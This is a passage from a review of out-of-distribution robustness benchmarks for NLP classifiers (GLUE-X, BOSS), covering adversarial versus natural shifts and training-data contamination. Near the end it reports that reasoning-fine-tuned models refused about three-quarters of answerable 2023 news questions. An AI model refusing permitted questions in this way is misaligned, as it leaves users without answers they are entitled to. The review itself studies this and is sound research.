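| SemEval | 46.68 | +2.13 | +2.98 | Mixed |
| SST | 75.07 | +2.06 | +1.41 | All higher |
| AdvCivil | 64.28 | +4.01 | +8.87 | All higher |
| Implicit Hate | 62.47 | −1.67 | −0.53 | All lower |
| ToxiGen | 68.94 | −3.73 | −4.05 | All lower |
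| ANLI | 37.19 | −3.75 | −6.91 | Mixed |
| ContractNLI | 38.79 | +7.84 | +18.65 | All higher |
| WANLI | 62.66 | −2.40 | −5.84 | Mixed |
| CoNLL | 70.6 | −3.1 | −3.2 | All lower |
| E-NER | 50.0 | +7.2 | +5.7 | All higher |
| WNUT | 43.2 | +2.1 | +3.1 | All higher |
| AdversarialQA | 49.93 | +0.95 | +0.41 | All lower |
| NewsQA | 64.36 | +1.70 | +2.25 | All higher |
| SearchQA | 38.27 | +0.72 | +1.99 | Mixed |

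LoRA and SAFT each beat plain fine-tuning on 10 of the 15 datasets. Averaged over all 15, LoRA gains 1.0 points and SAFT gains 1.8. SAFT raises the average score on every task, but it scores lower than plain fine-tuning on some toxicity and inference datasets. Without AdvCivil and ContractNLI, SAFT's overall gain disappears. The gains are most consistent in sentiment analysis and question answering, where both methods improve on all three datasets in each task.

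The two experiments gave similar results. On ten datasets, FreeLB, focal loss and label smoothing either all raised the score or all lowered it, and LoRA and SAFT changed it in the same direction on nine of the ten. If each match were a coin toss, nine or more would occur about 1% of the time. The experiments used separately trained baselines, so chance variation in one baseline is unlikely to explain the pattern. This supports Yuan and colleagues' observation that methods help or hurt consistently on particular datasets. All five methods may limit how closely the model fits its training data, which would help on legal documents and hurt on Reuters news.

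Weight averaging also keeps the model close to its pretrained state. It mixes the weights from before and after fine-tuning:

θ = (1 − λ)θ_pretrained + λθ_fine-tuned

On the shifted ImageNet pictures, a version of this method called WiSE-FT averaged 60.62, compared with 56.17 for plain fine-tuning and 61.32 for SAFT. *SAFT* doesn't test WiSE-FT on BOSS, and the image result may not carry over. The image model was already fairly accurate on ImageNet without fine-tuning, while T5-large starts near chance on MNLI. Mixing in T5-large's original weights might therefore weaken what it has learned about the task.

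### Grouping neurons and rewriting inputs

In *Unlocking Emergent Modularity in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Huang and Fu (2023) tested a different method on GLUE-X. In one or two of a model's later layers, they sorted neurons that tend to be active together into 64 groups. During training, the model uses only the 16 or 32 groups that best match each input. This may stop it from learning through neurons that are irrelevant to the task.

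Qiu and colleagues ran each experiment three times and ranked nine methods on the OOD datasets. Compared with LoRA alone, adding the groups improved the average rank from 4.86 to 4.37 for BERT-large and from 5.61 to 3.88 for GPT2-XL. ID scores also rose, by 0.74 and 0.84 points, so the method may improve models in general without adding effective robustness. The benefit remained when they merged the groups again after training, so the finished model is no more complicated to use.

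*Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting* leaves the classifier unchanged and rewrites the test texts. A language model with 7 billion parameters rewrites each text four times, and the classifier labels the original and all four versions. Averaging the classifier's probabilities or taking a vote gives the final label. The language model either paraphrases the text or is given 16 unlabelled examples from the training source and rewrites the text to resemble them, so a tweet might end up reading like a product review.

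| Classifier and task | Original text only | Random word insertion | Paraphrases | Rewrites in the style of the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, sentiment | 52.05 | 51.66 | 55.24 | 57.17 |
| T5, sentiment | 58.09 | 56.11 | 59.01 | 59.75 |
| Falcon-7B, sentiment | 46.77 | 45.82 | 45.15 | 43.79 |
| BERT, toxicity | 53.88 | 53.11 | 64.67 | 61.06 |
| T5, toxicity | 58.83 | 57.59 | 67.20 | 63.83 |
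| Falcon-7B, toxicity | 59.11 | 57.33 | 58.90 | 58.11 |

Each score is an average over BOSS's three OOD datasets for that task. Scores for altered texts are also averaged over four runs, which varied by half a point or less, so the gains for BERT and T5 aren't due to chance in the rewriting. Falcon-7B, a larger model that learned the task from examples in its prompt, showed no such gains. Random word insertion lowered scores in every case, and EDA's random edits mostly did the same when used in training.

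The toxicity gains call for some caution. For BERT with style rewrites, only harmless texts benefited, so the rewriting may work partly by making the classifier less likely to label any text toxic. The language model that did the rewriting also scored 71.76 on the toxicity data when prompted to label the texts directly, higher than any classifier it helped. It scored only 50.63 on sentiment, where combining it with a classifier worked better than using it alone.

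### Choosing settings without OOD data

Every robustness method has settings, such as FreeLB's maximum change ε or LoRA's rank. If researchers try several and report the one with the best OOD score, the method looks better than it is. Suppose four settings are all exactly as good as plain fine-tuning, but measured scores vary with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of the four will, on average, score about 1 point higher than a single run of plain fine-tuning.

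This may have affected the results in *SAFT*, which reports "the best OOD performance" for each task. The share of weights that SAFT trains differs between tasks, as does LoRA's rank, while plain fine-tuning has no comparable setting to adjust. The paper recommends training 0.1% of the weights as a good general choice. Results for all five tasks at that setting would be a fairer test.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued that a robustness method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. The simplest rule is to choose the setting with the best score on held-out ID data. But someone using this rule would never choose SAFT over plain fine-tuning on BOSS, because SAFT's ID score is lower on all five tasks. A method that reduces ID accuracy needs a different rule.

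Researchers can choose settings without OOD data by creating a small shift within the training source. For Amazon, they could train on 24 of the 29 product categories, choose the setting that does best on the other five, and then retrain on all 29. But a new product category is a much milder change than a move to tweets, so the chosen setting may not be the best one for tweets.

Researchers could also choose settings on one of BOSS's OOD datasets and test on the other two. This would probably work poorly for toxicity, because choosing on AdvCivil would favour SAFT, which scores 8.9 points higher than plain fine-tuning there but 0.5 lower on Implicit Hate and 4.1 lower on ToxiGen.

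Some settings can safely depend on ID data. To save computing time, *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting* also tests rewriting only the texts that leave the classifier uncertain, as measured by the entropy of its probabilities:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

The researchers set the cut-off using only labelled in-distribution data. With style rewrites, BERT kept 4.3 points of its 5.1-point gain on sentiment with only 57% of the texts rewritten.

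Someone who has labelled examples from the new source can use them to choose settings, but could also train on them. A fair comparison would then give plain fine-tuning the same labels.

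## Does robustness to adversarial text go with robustness to natural shifts?

Models that do well on adversarial text often do well on natural shifts too, but much of this link seems to arise because stronger models score higher on most tests. Among BOSS models with nearly equal in-distribution scores, there is no consistent link. In a randomised experiment on question answering, training on adversarially collected questions usually raised scores on other adversarial questions but lowered them on data from new sources.

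### Three kinds of adversarial test

Perturbation attacks edit existing texts slightly, in ways that shouldn't change the correct answer. Researchers can save the edited texts as a fixed dataset, such as BOSS's AdvCivil or the separate AdvGLUE. AdvGLUE consists of GLUE items with typos, replaced words, distracting sentences and other changes aimed at BERT and RoBERTa.

The texts in adversarially collected data, such as ANLI, AdversarialQA and much of DynaSent, fooled an earlier model, but they usually have no unedited version to compare them with. A low score can therefore come from harder content as well as misleading wording.

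To build a template set such as HANS, researchers start from a known shortcut, write sentence patterns on which it gives the wrong answer, and fill those patterns with different words. They don't need a model's errors to write the patterns, so the set doesn't favour models that differ from an earlier model.

A model can do well on one kind of test and badly on another. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters and examined those that scored at least 85% on ID data. The best inference model got 98.9% on the HANS items about shared words, but the best scores on the other two types were only about 70%. On ANLI's three rounds, the best scores were 66.0%, 53.5% and 49.6%. Gupta and colleagues also found that researchers had exaggerated the success of perturbation attacks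 and that simple defences could stop many of them, so a model's score against an attack depends partly on how good the attack is.

### Reasons for and against a link

The main reason to expect the two kinds of robustness to go together is that relying on shortcuts can undermine both. Suppose a sentiment model has learned that "refund" means a negative review. An attacker could fool it by adding a harmless sentence about refunds to a happy review, and the model would also misclassify a cheerful tweet about a tax refund. A model that had learned what the whole text means would get both right. *Robustness in Large Language Models* lists reliance on such patterns as a cause of failure on both adversarial text and natural shifts.

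Training against small edits might also help with natural shifts. According to *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), it gives models smoother decision boundaries, so their answers change less when the input shifts. A 2021 theoretical result supports this for test data within a limited distance of the training data. Typos may fall within that distance, but a move from product reviews to legal contracts probably doesn't. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reports a positive result for audio.

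Small edits keep a text's topic, length and most of its wording, while a natural shift can change all three. A model that judges reviews partly by their length would still work on reviews with typos but could fail on tweets. A model that relies on the word "terrible" could have the opposite problem, because the word usually signals a negative opinion in both reviews and tweets, but one typo can hide it. Training a model to depend less on single words might therefore protect it from typos but weaken its use of a clue that works on new data. Li and colleagues report that methods designed for one type of shift sometimes help with another and sometimes make it worse.

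### Studies that measured both

*On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested ten models by giving them instructions but no training examples. The adversarial tests were five AdvGLUE tasks and ANLI. The OOD tests were two datasets released in 2022: reviews from the shopping site Flipkart and medical diagnosis questions from DDXPlus. ChatGPT did best on all six adversarial tests and on DDXPlus, and tied for first on Flipkart.

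They don't report a correlation between the two kinds of test, but their scores give these rank correlations, where 1 means the same order of models:

| Adversarial test | With Flipkart | With DDXPlus |
|---|---|---|
| AdvGLUE, average of five tasks | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| ANLI | 0.14 | 0.08 |

With ten models, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level, so only the 0.88 qualifies. The ten results are not all independent. GPT-J and BLOOM have identical scores on seven of the eight datasets, probably because both repeated one answer for every item. Without BLOOM, the AdvGLUE correlations are 0.37 and 0.85. The low ANLI correlations are also weak evidence. Guessing gets 66.7% of ANLI items wrong, and nine of the ten models got between 57.7% and 70.0% wrong, so much of their ranking may be due to chance.

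General ability could explain the 0.88. The adversarial figures appear to be plain error rates, which count items a model would have got wrong even without the edits. The study has no ID scores, so it can't correct for this.

In *Generalized but not Robust?*, Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022) instead compared five ways of training the same model. They trained RoBERTa on SNLI for inference and BERT on Natural Questions for question answering. The five methods were plain fine-tuning, adding other datasets, making altered copies of the training texts, correcting for known biases, and filtering the data to keep only the tenth of the examples that were hardest to solve with simple shortcuts.

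| Training method | Inference: ID | Inference: OOD | Inference: edited ID texts | Questions: ID | Questions: OOD | Questions: edited ID texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 89.6 | 61.7 | 79.7 | 63.8 | 32.9 | 59.5 |
| Extra datasets | 87.8 | 63.3 | 80.0 | 65.1 | 42.7 | 61.0 |
| Altered copies | 87.2 | 63.1 | 80.0 | 63.8 | 32.4 | 60.5 |
| Bias correction | 81.8 | 63.4 | 80.1 | 64.6 | 34.3 | 60.6 |
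| Filtering | 62.6 | 65.8 | 64.3 | 49.6 | 21.4 | 47.4 |

For question answering, the OOD column covers six datasets from other sources, and its scores have a rank correlation of 0.90 with the scores on edited texts. But this correlation is based on only five training methods, and their order by ID score is exactly the same as their order by score on edited texts, so general ability is enough to explain the correlation.

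The inference results don't test natural shifts, because the OOD sets are HANS and other sets built to expose particular weaknesses. Over all five methods, the rank correlation between results on these sets and results on edited texts is zero. Leaving out the filtering method raises it to 1, because the other four rank in the same order on both tests. But those four differ little, by at most 1.7 points on the OOD sets and 0.4 on edited texts.

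Gokhale and colleagues conclude that filtering significantly hurts adversarial robustness, but their scores show only that it made the models worse at the task, not more sensitive to edits. The filtered inference model scored 15 points below the plain one on edited texts, but it was already 27 points below on unedited ones. The edits lowered the plain model's score by 10 points and did not lower the filtered model's. In question answering, they lowered the plain model's score by 4.2 points and the filtered model's by 2.2.

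The only correlation the paper calculates is from images of handwritten digits. Models trained on more images did better both on digits in other styles and under adversarial attack. Since extra training data can improve both scores, this doesn't show that one kind of robustness causes the other.

Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024) asked this question most directly in *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*. They tested Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mixtral-8x7B on two sets of perturbed texts or prompts and on samples from Flipkart and DDXPlus. They ran each model normally and with each of two aids. One, designed to counter attacks, had the model find and correct suspicious parts of the input. The other, designed for natural shifts, had the model rewrite the input to resemble given examples.

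They found a neutral relationship for the 7B model, a negative one for the 13B model and a positive one for Mixtral. Each "correlation" is the slope of a line fitted within one model, with only three or four settings for each dataset. Before fitting the line, they rescaled every dataset's scores:

rescaled score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

This makes small and large differences look the same. Mixtral's accuracy ranged from 80.7% to 85.0% on Flipkart and from 37.0% to 60.0% on DDXPlus, but both ranges become 0 to 1. One of the 7B model's DDXPlus accuracies, 60.0%, also looks like a misprint for 16.0%, judging by the matching recall. Yang, Tab and colleagues attribute the negative slope largely to one result, the 13B model's fall from 77.4% to 58.3% on perturbed prompts when it used the first aid.

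Without any aid, however, the three models ranked in the same order on the perturbed prompts, on Flipkart and on DDXPlus, with Mixtral best and the 7B model worst. Three models are far too few for a reliable correlation, but differences in general ability would produce this pattern.

### Comparing equally able models

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely adversarial scores follow general ability. They gave 26 chat models an ability score based on twelve tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The ability score had a rank correlation of 0.82 with ANLI scores, 0.66 with AdvGLUE and 0.46 with AdvGLUE++, a version with stronger attacks. The correlation was 0.62 for the ordinary GLUE tasks on which AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++ are based, so AdvGLUE was no better than plain GLUE at separating robustness from ability. Resistance to attacks on models' safety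 rules correlated negatively with ability, with values between −0.28 and −0.43. They did not test natural shifts in text.

To remove the effect of ability, researchers can compare models with equal ID scores. If there are too few such models, they can calculate a partial correlation. Let r be the correlation between adversarial and natural scores, a the correlation between adversarial and ID scores, and n the correlation between natural and ID scores. Then

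partial correlation = (r − an) / √((1 − a²)(1 − n²))

If r is 0.6 and both a and n are 0.8, the result is (0.6 − 0.64) / 0.36 = −0.11, so the apparent link of 0.6 would disappear.

On some natural shifts, differences in ability account for most of the differences in models' scores. In the question-answering study by Miller and colleagues, SQuAD scores explained 94% of the variance in scores on Amazon reviews after the Φ⁻¹ transformation. But two versions of XLNet with nearly equal SQuAD scores, 95.1 and 94.9, scored 81.7 and 85.7 on the Amazon questions. Testing many such pairs on adversarially edited text would show whether the model that handles new sources better also handles the edits better.

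The scores that Yuan and colleagues published for BOSS allow a rough version of this comparison. On each of four tasks, five or six fine-tuned versions of T5 have ID scores within about 1.5 points of each other. They include plain fine-tuning, several robustness methods and the larger T5-3B. The rank correlations between their scores on the adversarial set and on the natural sets are:

| Task | Adversarial set | Natural sets | Versions of T5 | Rank correlation |
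|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | DynaSent | SemEval, SST | 6 | −0.03 |
| Toxicity | AdvCivil | Implicit Hate | 5 | −0.60 |
| Inference | ANLI | ContractNLI | 5 | 0.30 |
| Question answering | AdversarialQA | NewsQA, SearchQA | 5 | 0.50 |

The four correlations average close to zero, and none is significant. Many of the differences between versions are no larger than the variation between training runs. The toxicity result may also reflect AdvCivil's unusual share of toxic comments. There is no sign of a strong link in these figures, though a moderate one is still possible.

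*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) provides stronger evidence from a controlled experiment. The researchers randomly assigned crowdworkers to write either ordinary questions or questions meant to fool a model, all from the same passages. They built training sets of equal size and trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA ten times on each set.

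RoBERTa scored 6.2 to 9.3 points higher on three older adversarial sets when trained on questions that had fooled BERT than when trained on ordinary questions. But on twelve question-answering datasets from other sources, models trained on adversarial questions typically did worse. Results were similar when the new questions were added to an existing training set instead of used alone.

The experiment also tested whether it matters that adversarial questions actually fool a model. RoBERTa answered 74.4% of ordinary questions exactly right after ordinary training, 72.5% after training on a random sample of the adversarial questions, and 67.9% after training only on those that had fooled BERT. Most of the loss therefore came from selecting questions that BERT got wrong. This shows that training on adversarial data can hurt performance on natural shifts, but not that models already robust to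 adversarial text do worse on them.

### What a combined average hides

If the two kinds of robustness don't reliably go together, very different models can get the same average score. A model that scores 70 on natural data and 40 on adversarial data averages 55, and so does a model with those scores reversed.

Four of BOSS's five tasks include one set that Yuan and colleagues describe as adversarial. They publish a separate score for each dataset, but later users have averaged the three OOD sets for a task, which gives the adversarial set a third of the weight. Leaving it out changes several rankings:

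| Task and set left out | System | Average of three sets | Average without the adversarial set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, AdvCivil | gpt-3.5-turbo with examples | 70.43 | 65.37 |
| | text-davinci-003 with examples | 68.31 | 69.48 |
| | T5-3B, fine-tuned | 64.84 | 66.88 |
| | T5 with FreeLB | 64.58 | 65.10 |
| | T5, plain fine-tuning | 63.36 | 66.30 |
| Inference, ANLI | text-davinci-003 with examples | 53.18 | 54.33 |
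| | T5-3B, fine-tuned | 51.90 | 54.87 |
| Question answering, AdversarialQA | T5-3B, fine-tuned | 52.88 | 50.58 |
| | T5 with FreeLB | 51.89 | 52.30 |
| | T5, plain fine-tuning | 50.81 | 50.62 |

In toxicity detection, gpt-3.5-turbo falls from first place to fourth, and plain fine-tuning overtakes FreeLB. (These T5 scores are from the first of the two published versions.) AdvCivil has more influence than its one-third weight suggests because the five systems' scores span 23 points on it but only 9 on each of the other two sets.

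In question answering, T5-3B's lead over the smaller T5 comes entirely from AdversarialQA. On news articles and search results, the larger model is no better on average. The change in inference is small, from a 1.3-point lead for text-davinci-003 to a 0.5-point lead for T5-3B. The second column still includes the machine-generated ToxiGen and WANLI, so it doesn't measure only natural shifts.

Reporting separate averages for natural and adversarial sets would avoid this problem. A company moving its review classifier to a new website mainly needs the natural average. A forum whose users try to get abuse past a filter also needs adversarial scores, preferably from attacks on its own filter, because AdvCivil's edits were designed to fool a different model.

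GLUE-X is less affected because HANS is one of two test sets for one of its eight tasks. If the two sets count equally, a 20-point change on HANS changes the overall GLUE-X score by 1.25 points, while the same change on AdvCivil changes BOSS's toxicity average by 6.7 points.

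## Can these suites test models trained on most of the web?

GLUE-X and BOSS can't reliably test how a model trained on most of the web handles unfamiliar data, because the model may have already seen their datasets, including the labels. The suites are still useful for testing small classifiers, as long as researchers know which labelled data the classifiers learned from.

### Prompted models in 2023

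Yuan and colleagues compared their fine-tuned models with larger ones that received an instruction and some worked examples from the ID dataset. The table gives results for the two strongest, both OpenAI models long out of date. Each OOD figure is an average over three datasets.

| Task | Fine-tuned model: ID | OOD | text-davinci-003: ID | OOD | gpt-3.5-turbo: ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
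| Sentiment | 90.94 | 57.48 | 84.60 | 73.66 | 87.75 | 72.50 |
| Toxicity | 88.63 | 59.57 | 78.18 | 68.31 | 60.16 | 70.43 |
| Inference | 89.40 | 45.52 | 71.21 | 53.18 | 68.12 | 49.51 |
| Named entities | 79.89 | 54.19 | 48.56 | 48.48 | 40.21 | 43.68 |
| Question answering | 93.14 | 50.81 | 82.33 | 60.64 | 82.82 | 55.08 |

The fine-tuned models scored higher on all five in-distribution datasets, but the prompted models had higher out-of-distribution (OOD) averages on every task except named entity recognition. On DynaSent, gpt-3.5-turbo scored 77.18, compared with 47.38 for T5. It did worse than the fine-tuned models on WANLI (49.47 against 63.32) and WNUT (35.25 against 45.45). Of the fifteen OOD datasets, gpt-3.5-turbo beat the fine-tuned models on seven and text-davinci-003 beat them on nine.

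Yuan and colleagues conclude that prompted models are the better choice for OOD data, but their comparison favours those models because BOSS mostly kept datasets on which its own fine-tuned model had done badly. text-davinci-003 beat the fine-tuned model on all four adversarial sets but on only five of the other eleven. It may also have learned some answers in training. SearchQA's questions come from a quiz show, and a model that has already learned an answer doesn't have to find it in the search results. That could be why text-davinci-003 scored 69.55 there and T5 only 37.47.

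The worked examples added little. Over the fifteen OOD datasets, text-davinci-003 averaged 56.0 with only an instruction and 60.9 with examples, while gpt-3.5-turbo averaged 56.7 and 58.2. These models had learned most of what they knew about the tasks before seeing any Amazon reviews in a prompt, so calling Amazon their "source" is misleading.

GLUE-X has the same problem. Yang and colleagues tested a GPT-3.5 model that was given just one GLUE example per label, and its score still dropped by 11.49 points, only about 3 fewer than that of the fully fine-tuned ELECTRA-large. So few examples can hardly explain a drop that large, so either the OOD datasets are harder for any model or GPT-3.5 had already trained on GLUE. The scores fit both explanations, so Yang and colleagues warn readers to treat them with caution.

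### How contamination distorts a drop

Contamination is the presence of test data in a model's training data. It can make a drop look larger or smaller than it is. Suppose a model gets a share a of unseen ID items right and a share b of unseen OOD items, and has memorised the answers to a share c of the ID items and d of the OOD items. Then

measured drop = [a + c(1 − a)] − [b + d(1 − b)]

With a = 0.8 and b = 0.7, the real drop is 10 points. If the model has memorised half of the ID items, its ID score rises to 90% and the drop doubles to 20 points. If it has memorised half of the OOD items instead, its OOD score rises to 85%, and it seems to do 5 points better on shifted data than on familiar data.

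Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, describe a less obvious problem, which is that a model may have trained on labelled examples of a task without seeing the test items. This can spoil an OOD test too. A model trained on ANLI's training section has learned what ANLI's items look like and how its annotators used the labels, so ANLI is no longer OOD for that model, even if every test item is new.

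### How researchers look for contamination

If a model's training data are available, researchers can search them for test items, usually by matching runs of words. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, describes a search based on runs of eight words. This search can't find paraphrased or translated items. The developers removed matches only for the 18 benchmarks on which they report results, so an older dataset outside those 18 could remain in the training data.

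*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) also looks for reworded copies. It compares embeddings of benchmark items with embeddings of the training data for Olmo 3, an open model, and uses a language model to judge the closest matches. For ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, it found many exact copies and a few reworded ones. It found none for MuSR, another benchmark.

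When a company keeps its training data secret, researchers have to look for signs in the model's behaviour that it has seen the test items. They can ask it to recite the items or examine the probabilities it gives to them. *MOSLD-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, when asked to find categories in a set of Turkish texts, immediately proposed nearly all of the dataset's original labels. The paper attributes this to knowledge from pretraining, although common category names may also be easy to guess. *BenchMarker* (2026) searches the web for each item instead of testing a particular model, and assumes that at least one model has trained on whatever is there.

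Searching the training data can prove that a model saw a test item but can't reliably rule it out, so Li and Flanigan also looked at when datasets were released. They tested 12 models released between 2020 and 2023 on 16 classification datasets, including SST-2, RTE, QNLI and MRPC. If a dataset was released before a model's training data was collected, the model was significantly more likely to do better than always guessing the most common label. The accuracy of fine-tuned models on the datasets didn't correlate with release date, so the newer ones weren't simply harder.

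Another part of their evidence is weaker. They counted task examples in the fine-tuning data of Alpaca and Vicuna, two models based on LLaMA, and compared both models' scores with LLaMA's. Vicuna's data had 33 examples of RTE, and its score on RTE was 10.6% higher than LLaMA's. But Alpaca's biggest gain, 24.2%, was on a dataset with no examples in its fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on instructions can evidently improve a model's score on a task even without examples of that task.

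### Which of the suites' datasets have models seen?

*Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) compiles 566 entries on 91 datasets from 23 contributors. Several of the entries concern datasets in GLUE-X or BOSS.

| Dataset | Models or training data with reported overlap |
|---|---|
| GLUE | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, C4, the Pile |
| IMDb, Yelp | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 |
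| CoNLL | GPT-3.5 |
| ANLI | GPT-3, models trained on Flan |
| SNLI, SciTail, SICK | C4, the Pile |
| AdversarialQA | C4, the Pile |

C4 and the Pile are large text collections for pretraining. The report counts any overlap above 0%, so an entry can mean that a few items overlap or that a whole dataset does. The overlapping text doesn't always include the answers. C4 consists of web pages from April 2019, and AdversarialQA came out in 2020, so their overlap is presumably in the Wikipedia passages, not the questions.

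Flan, a collection of datasets rewritten as instructions, is a more serious case because it includes the correct answers. According to *Contrastive Instruction Tuning* (2024), it contains MNLI, ANLI, SST-2, IMDb, Yelp, MRPC and QQP. *SMART* (2024) also lists SQuAD, AdversarialQA and SciTail among Flan's tasks. Training on all of Flan therefore gives a model labeled examples from both datasets in several shift pairs, including MNLI to ANLI and SQuAD to AdversarialQA.

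Developers still use Flan. In *Olmo 3* (2025), it makes up 5% of a 100-billion-token mix for a middle stage of training. The mix reuses the Flan data from OLMo 2, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) notes exclude items from evaluation benchmarks. Whether ANLI or IMDb remains depends on which datasets the developers counted as benchmarks. Anyone can check because the data are public, unlike those of most leading models.

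### What can still count as a shift?

Without the training data, researchers can't establish that a dataset is out of distribution for a prompted model. Some assume it is, as Yang, Tab and colleagues did for Flipkart reviews and medical questions with Llama 2 and Mixtral.

Researchers do control the examples in the prompt, so they can study a shift between those examples and the text to be labelled, as Calderon and colleagues did. In BOSS, this shift hardly mattered. With LLaMA-7B included, the experiment described earlier made 30 comparisons between ID and OOD examples across three models. ID examples gave the higher score in 18 of them, but OOD examples did better on average, by less than 0.1 points. By the earlier estimates, fine-tuned models lose between 11 and 37 points when trained on the ID dataset instead of the OOD one.

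Yuan and colleagues describe ID examples as generally more effective. LLaMA-7B and text-davinci-003 each did better with them in seven of ten comparisons, but gpt-3.5-turbo did so in only four.

Researchers can also change the style of the text. *Robustness in Large Language Models* lists unfamiliar styles, subjects and languages among the OOD challenges for language models. The safety test *aiXamine* (2025) uses SST-2 sentences rewritten in other styles, such as with "doth" in place of "do". Film reviews in Elizabethan English must be rare on the web, but Elizabethan English itself isn't, so a large model may handle them easily.

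It is also unclear which distribution a shifted test should represent. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) argue in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* that this depends on the application, so no single benchmark can represent every application. They varied how much each item counted towards the average on four benchmarks, including ANLI. Scores changed by up to 10%, and models moved up or down by as many as five places. The same objection applies to BOSS's inference average, which gives ContractNLI, ANLI and WANLI a third of the weight each, even though a law firm would care far more about ContractNLI than about the other two.

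### How newer models score

At least one of GLUE-X's test sets, IMDb, is now too easy to separate good models. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models on it in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, and all scored between 95% and 97%. They used only 100 reviews, so differences this small could be due to chance.

DynaSent had more room for improvement in 2025, when GPT-4o still scored well below people in Beno's tests. It is unclear whether DynaSent, ANLI, WANLI or WNUT still separates the strongest models of 2026. Even if one does, the differences in score may have little to do with robustness. Once models interpret nearly every sentence in a test correctly, most of their remaining errors are probably on items that are ambiguous or whose labels follow an unusual rule.

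Developers don't seem to treat such tests as a priority. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) found no evaluation of out-of-distribution robustness in the technical reports they checked, which included those for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that separate robustness tests may deserve less attention, because a model becomes robust on a task as a by-product of mastering it. They define robustness as giving the same answer however the user puts the question. They tested 100 items from each of six datasets, each in 24 versions, varying the wording, the worked examples and the temperature (how random the model's output is), or adding stray characters. An item counts as robust only if all 24 answers agree.

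On IMDb, between 81% and 94% of items passed. If a model had an independent 96% chance of answering each version correctly, it would get all 24 right on only

0.96²⁴ = 38%

of items. The models' errors were therefore concentrated on a few reviews instead of appearing at random. Over all models and datasets, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness.

This result doesn't extend to the shifts in GLUE-X and BOSS, and Ashury-Tahan and colleagues limit their claim to changes that preserve meaning. T5 classified Amazon reviews with high accuracy but still misclassified half of the tweets. It may well have learned to classify reviews rather than sentiment in general, and a model good at sentiment in general may well handle both. But only tests on several sources can show that a model has that general ability.

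Even for rewording, accuracy doesn't always predict consistency. Two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, scored within a point of each other in accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but gpt-oss-120b was consistent on 78% of the questions and gpt-oss-20b on only 56%.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also think contamination is unlikely to explain their results, partly because the models did not favour any one version of the items. But a model that has memorised a review's label could recall it at any temperature and with any worked examples.

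### Questions from after the training data

Yuan and colleagues point out that a shift in time is the only kind one can be sure of for large models. A model can't have trained on text written after its training data was collected.

Kini and colleagues tested language models on RealTimeQA, a set of questions about the news, using questions from 2023 and questions from August to December 2025. The later questions came after the training cutoffs of all the models tested. Ordinary instruction-tuned models gave exactly the right answer to 6.3% of the older questions and 5.2% of the newer ones. Versions with extra reinforcement learning for reasoning fell from 6.4% to 3.8%. The models were small, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and scores this low leave little room for a drop.

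The refusal rates are more informative, because a model should decline to answer questions about events it can't know about. The instruction-tuned models declined 24.5% of the 2025 questions, and the versions trained with reinforcement learning declined 16.7%. Models fine-tuned on written-out reasoning declined 77.4%, but they also declined 73.6% of the 2023 questions, so they were refusing most questions whatever the year.

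News questions test knowledge more than generalisation, since even a skilled model can't name the winner of an election it has never read about. A time-based version of BOSS would instead need new reviews, tweets and contracts, where the answer depends on the text itself. The shift might be mild, because a review of headphones from 2026 reads much like one from 2023. The test would also go out of date, because publishing it could put it into the next models' training data. Sometimes testing a model on the data is enough to do this. Li and Flanigan suspect that OpenAI's models learned from a dataset called FOMC before its release, because its creators had already tested the models on it.

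### Where the suites still work

The suites' original design is sound when researchers know which labelled data a model learned from. *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?* (2026) applies the same design to detectors of AI-written text. It trains BERT and other classifiers on the RAID dataset, then tests them on academic abstracts from CHEAT and on texts in several languages from M4. All the detectors did worse on the new datasets, including Binoculars, which needs no labelled training texts. Some of the loss therefore probably comes from harder data rather than the change of source.

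The design works well for moderation filters. If a company fine-tunes a small filter on Civil Comments, BOSS's other toxicity datasets are a reasonable test of how it will perform on less familiar abuse. The company should measure accuracy on toxic and harmless comments separately, because the proportion of each varies greatly between datasets.

It is less clear how well these suites can test probes, which are small classifiers that use a large model's internal activations, for instance to flag harmful requests. Researchers know every label the probe trained on, but the large model may have trained on the OOD dataset, which could inflate the probe's score relative to new text. Comparing several probes on the same model reduces this problem, since they all use the same activations.

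Even a small model may have seen some of the test sentences in pretraining. The original T5 was pretrained on labelled data from SST-2 as well as QQP, and SST-2 uses the same film-review sentences as BOSS's SST set. If Yuan and colleagues used that version of T5, SST was not wholly new to their model, which may be one reason it did so much better there than on tweets. Models such as BERT and ELECTRA avoid this problem because they were pretrained only on unlabelled text.

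Researchers can also use the suites to compare two versions of one large model, as in the 2024 study that tested quantized models on BOSS datasets. Storing a model's weights at lower precision doesn't change the data it was trained on, so a lower score still shows that compression hurt performance. The comparison doesn't show how well either version would do on data that wasn't in its training set.
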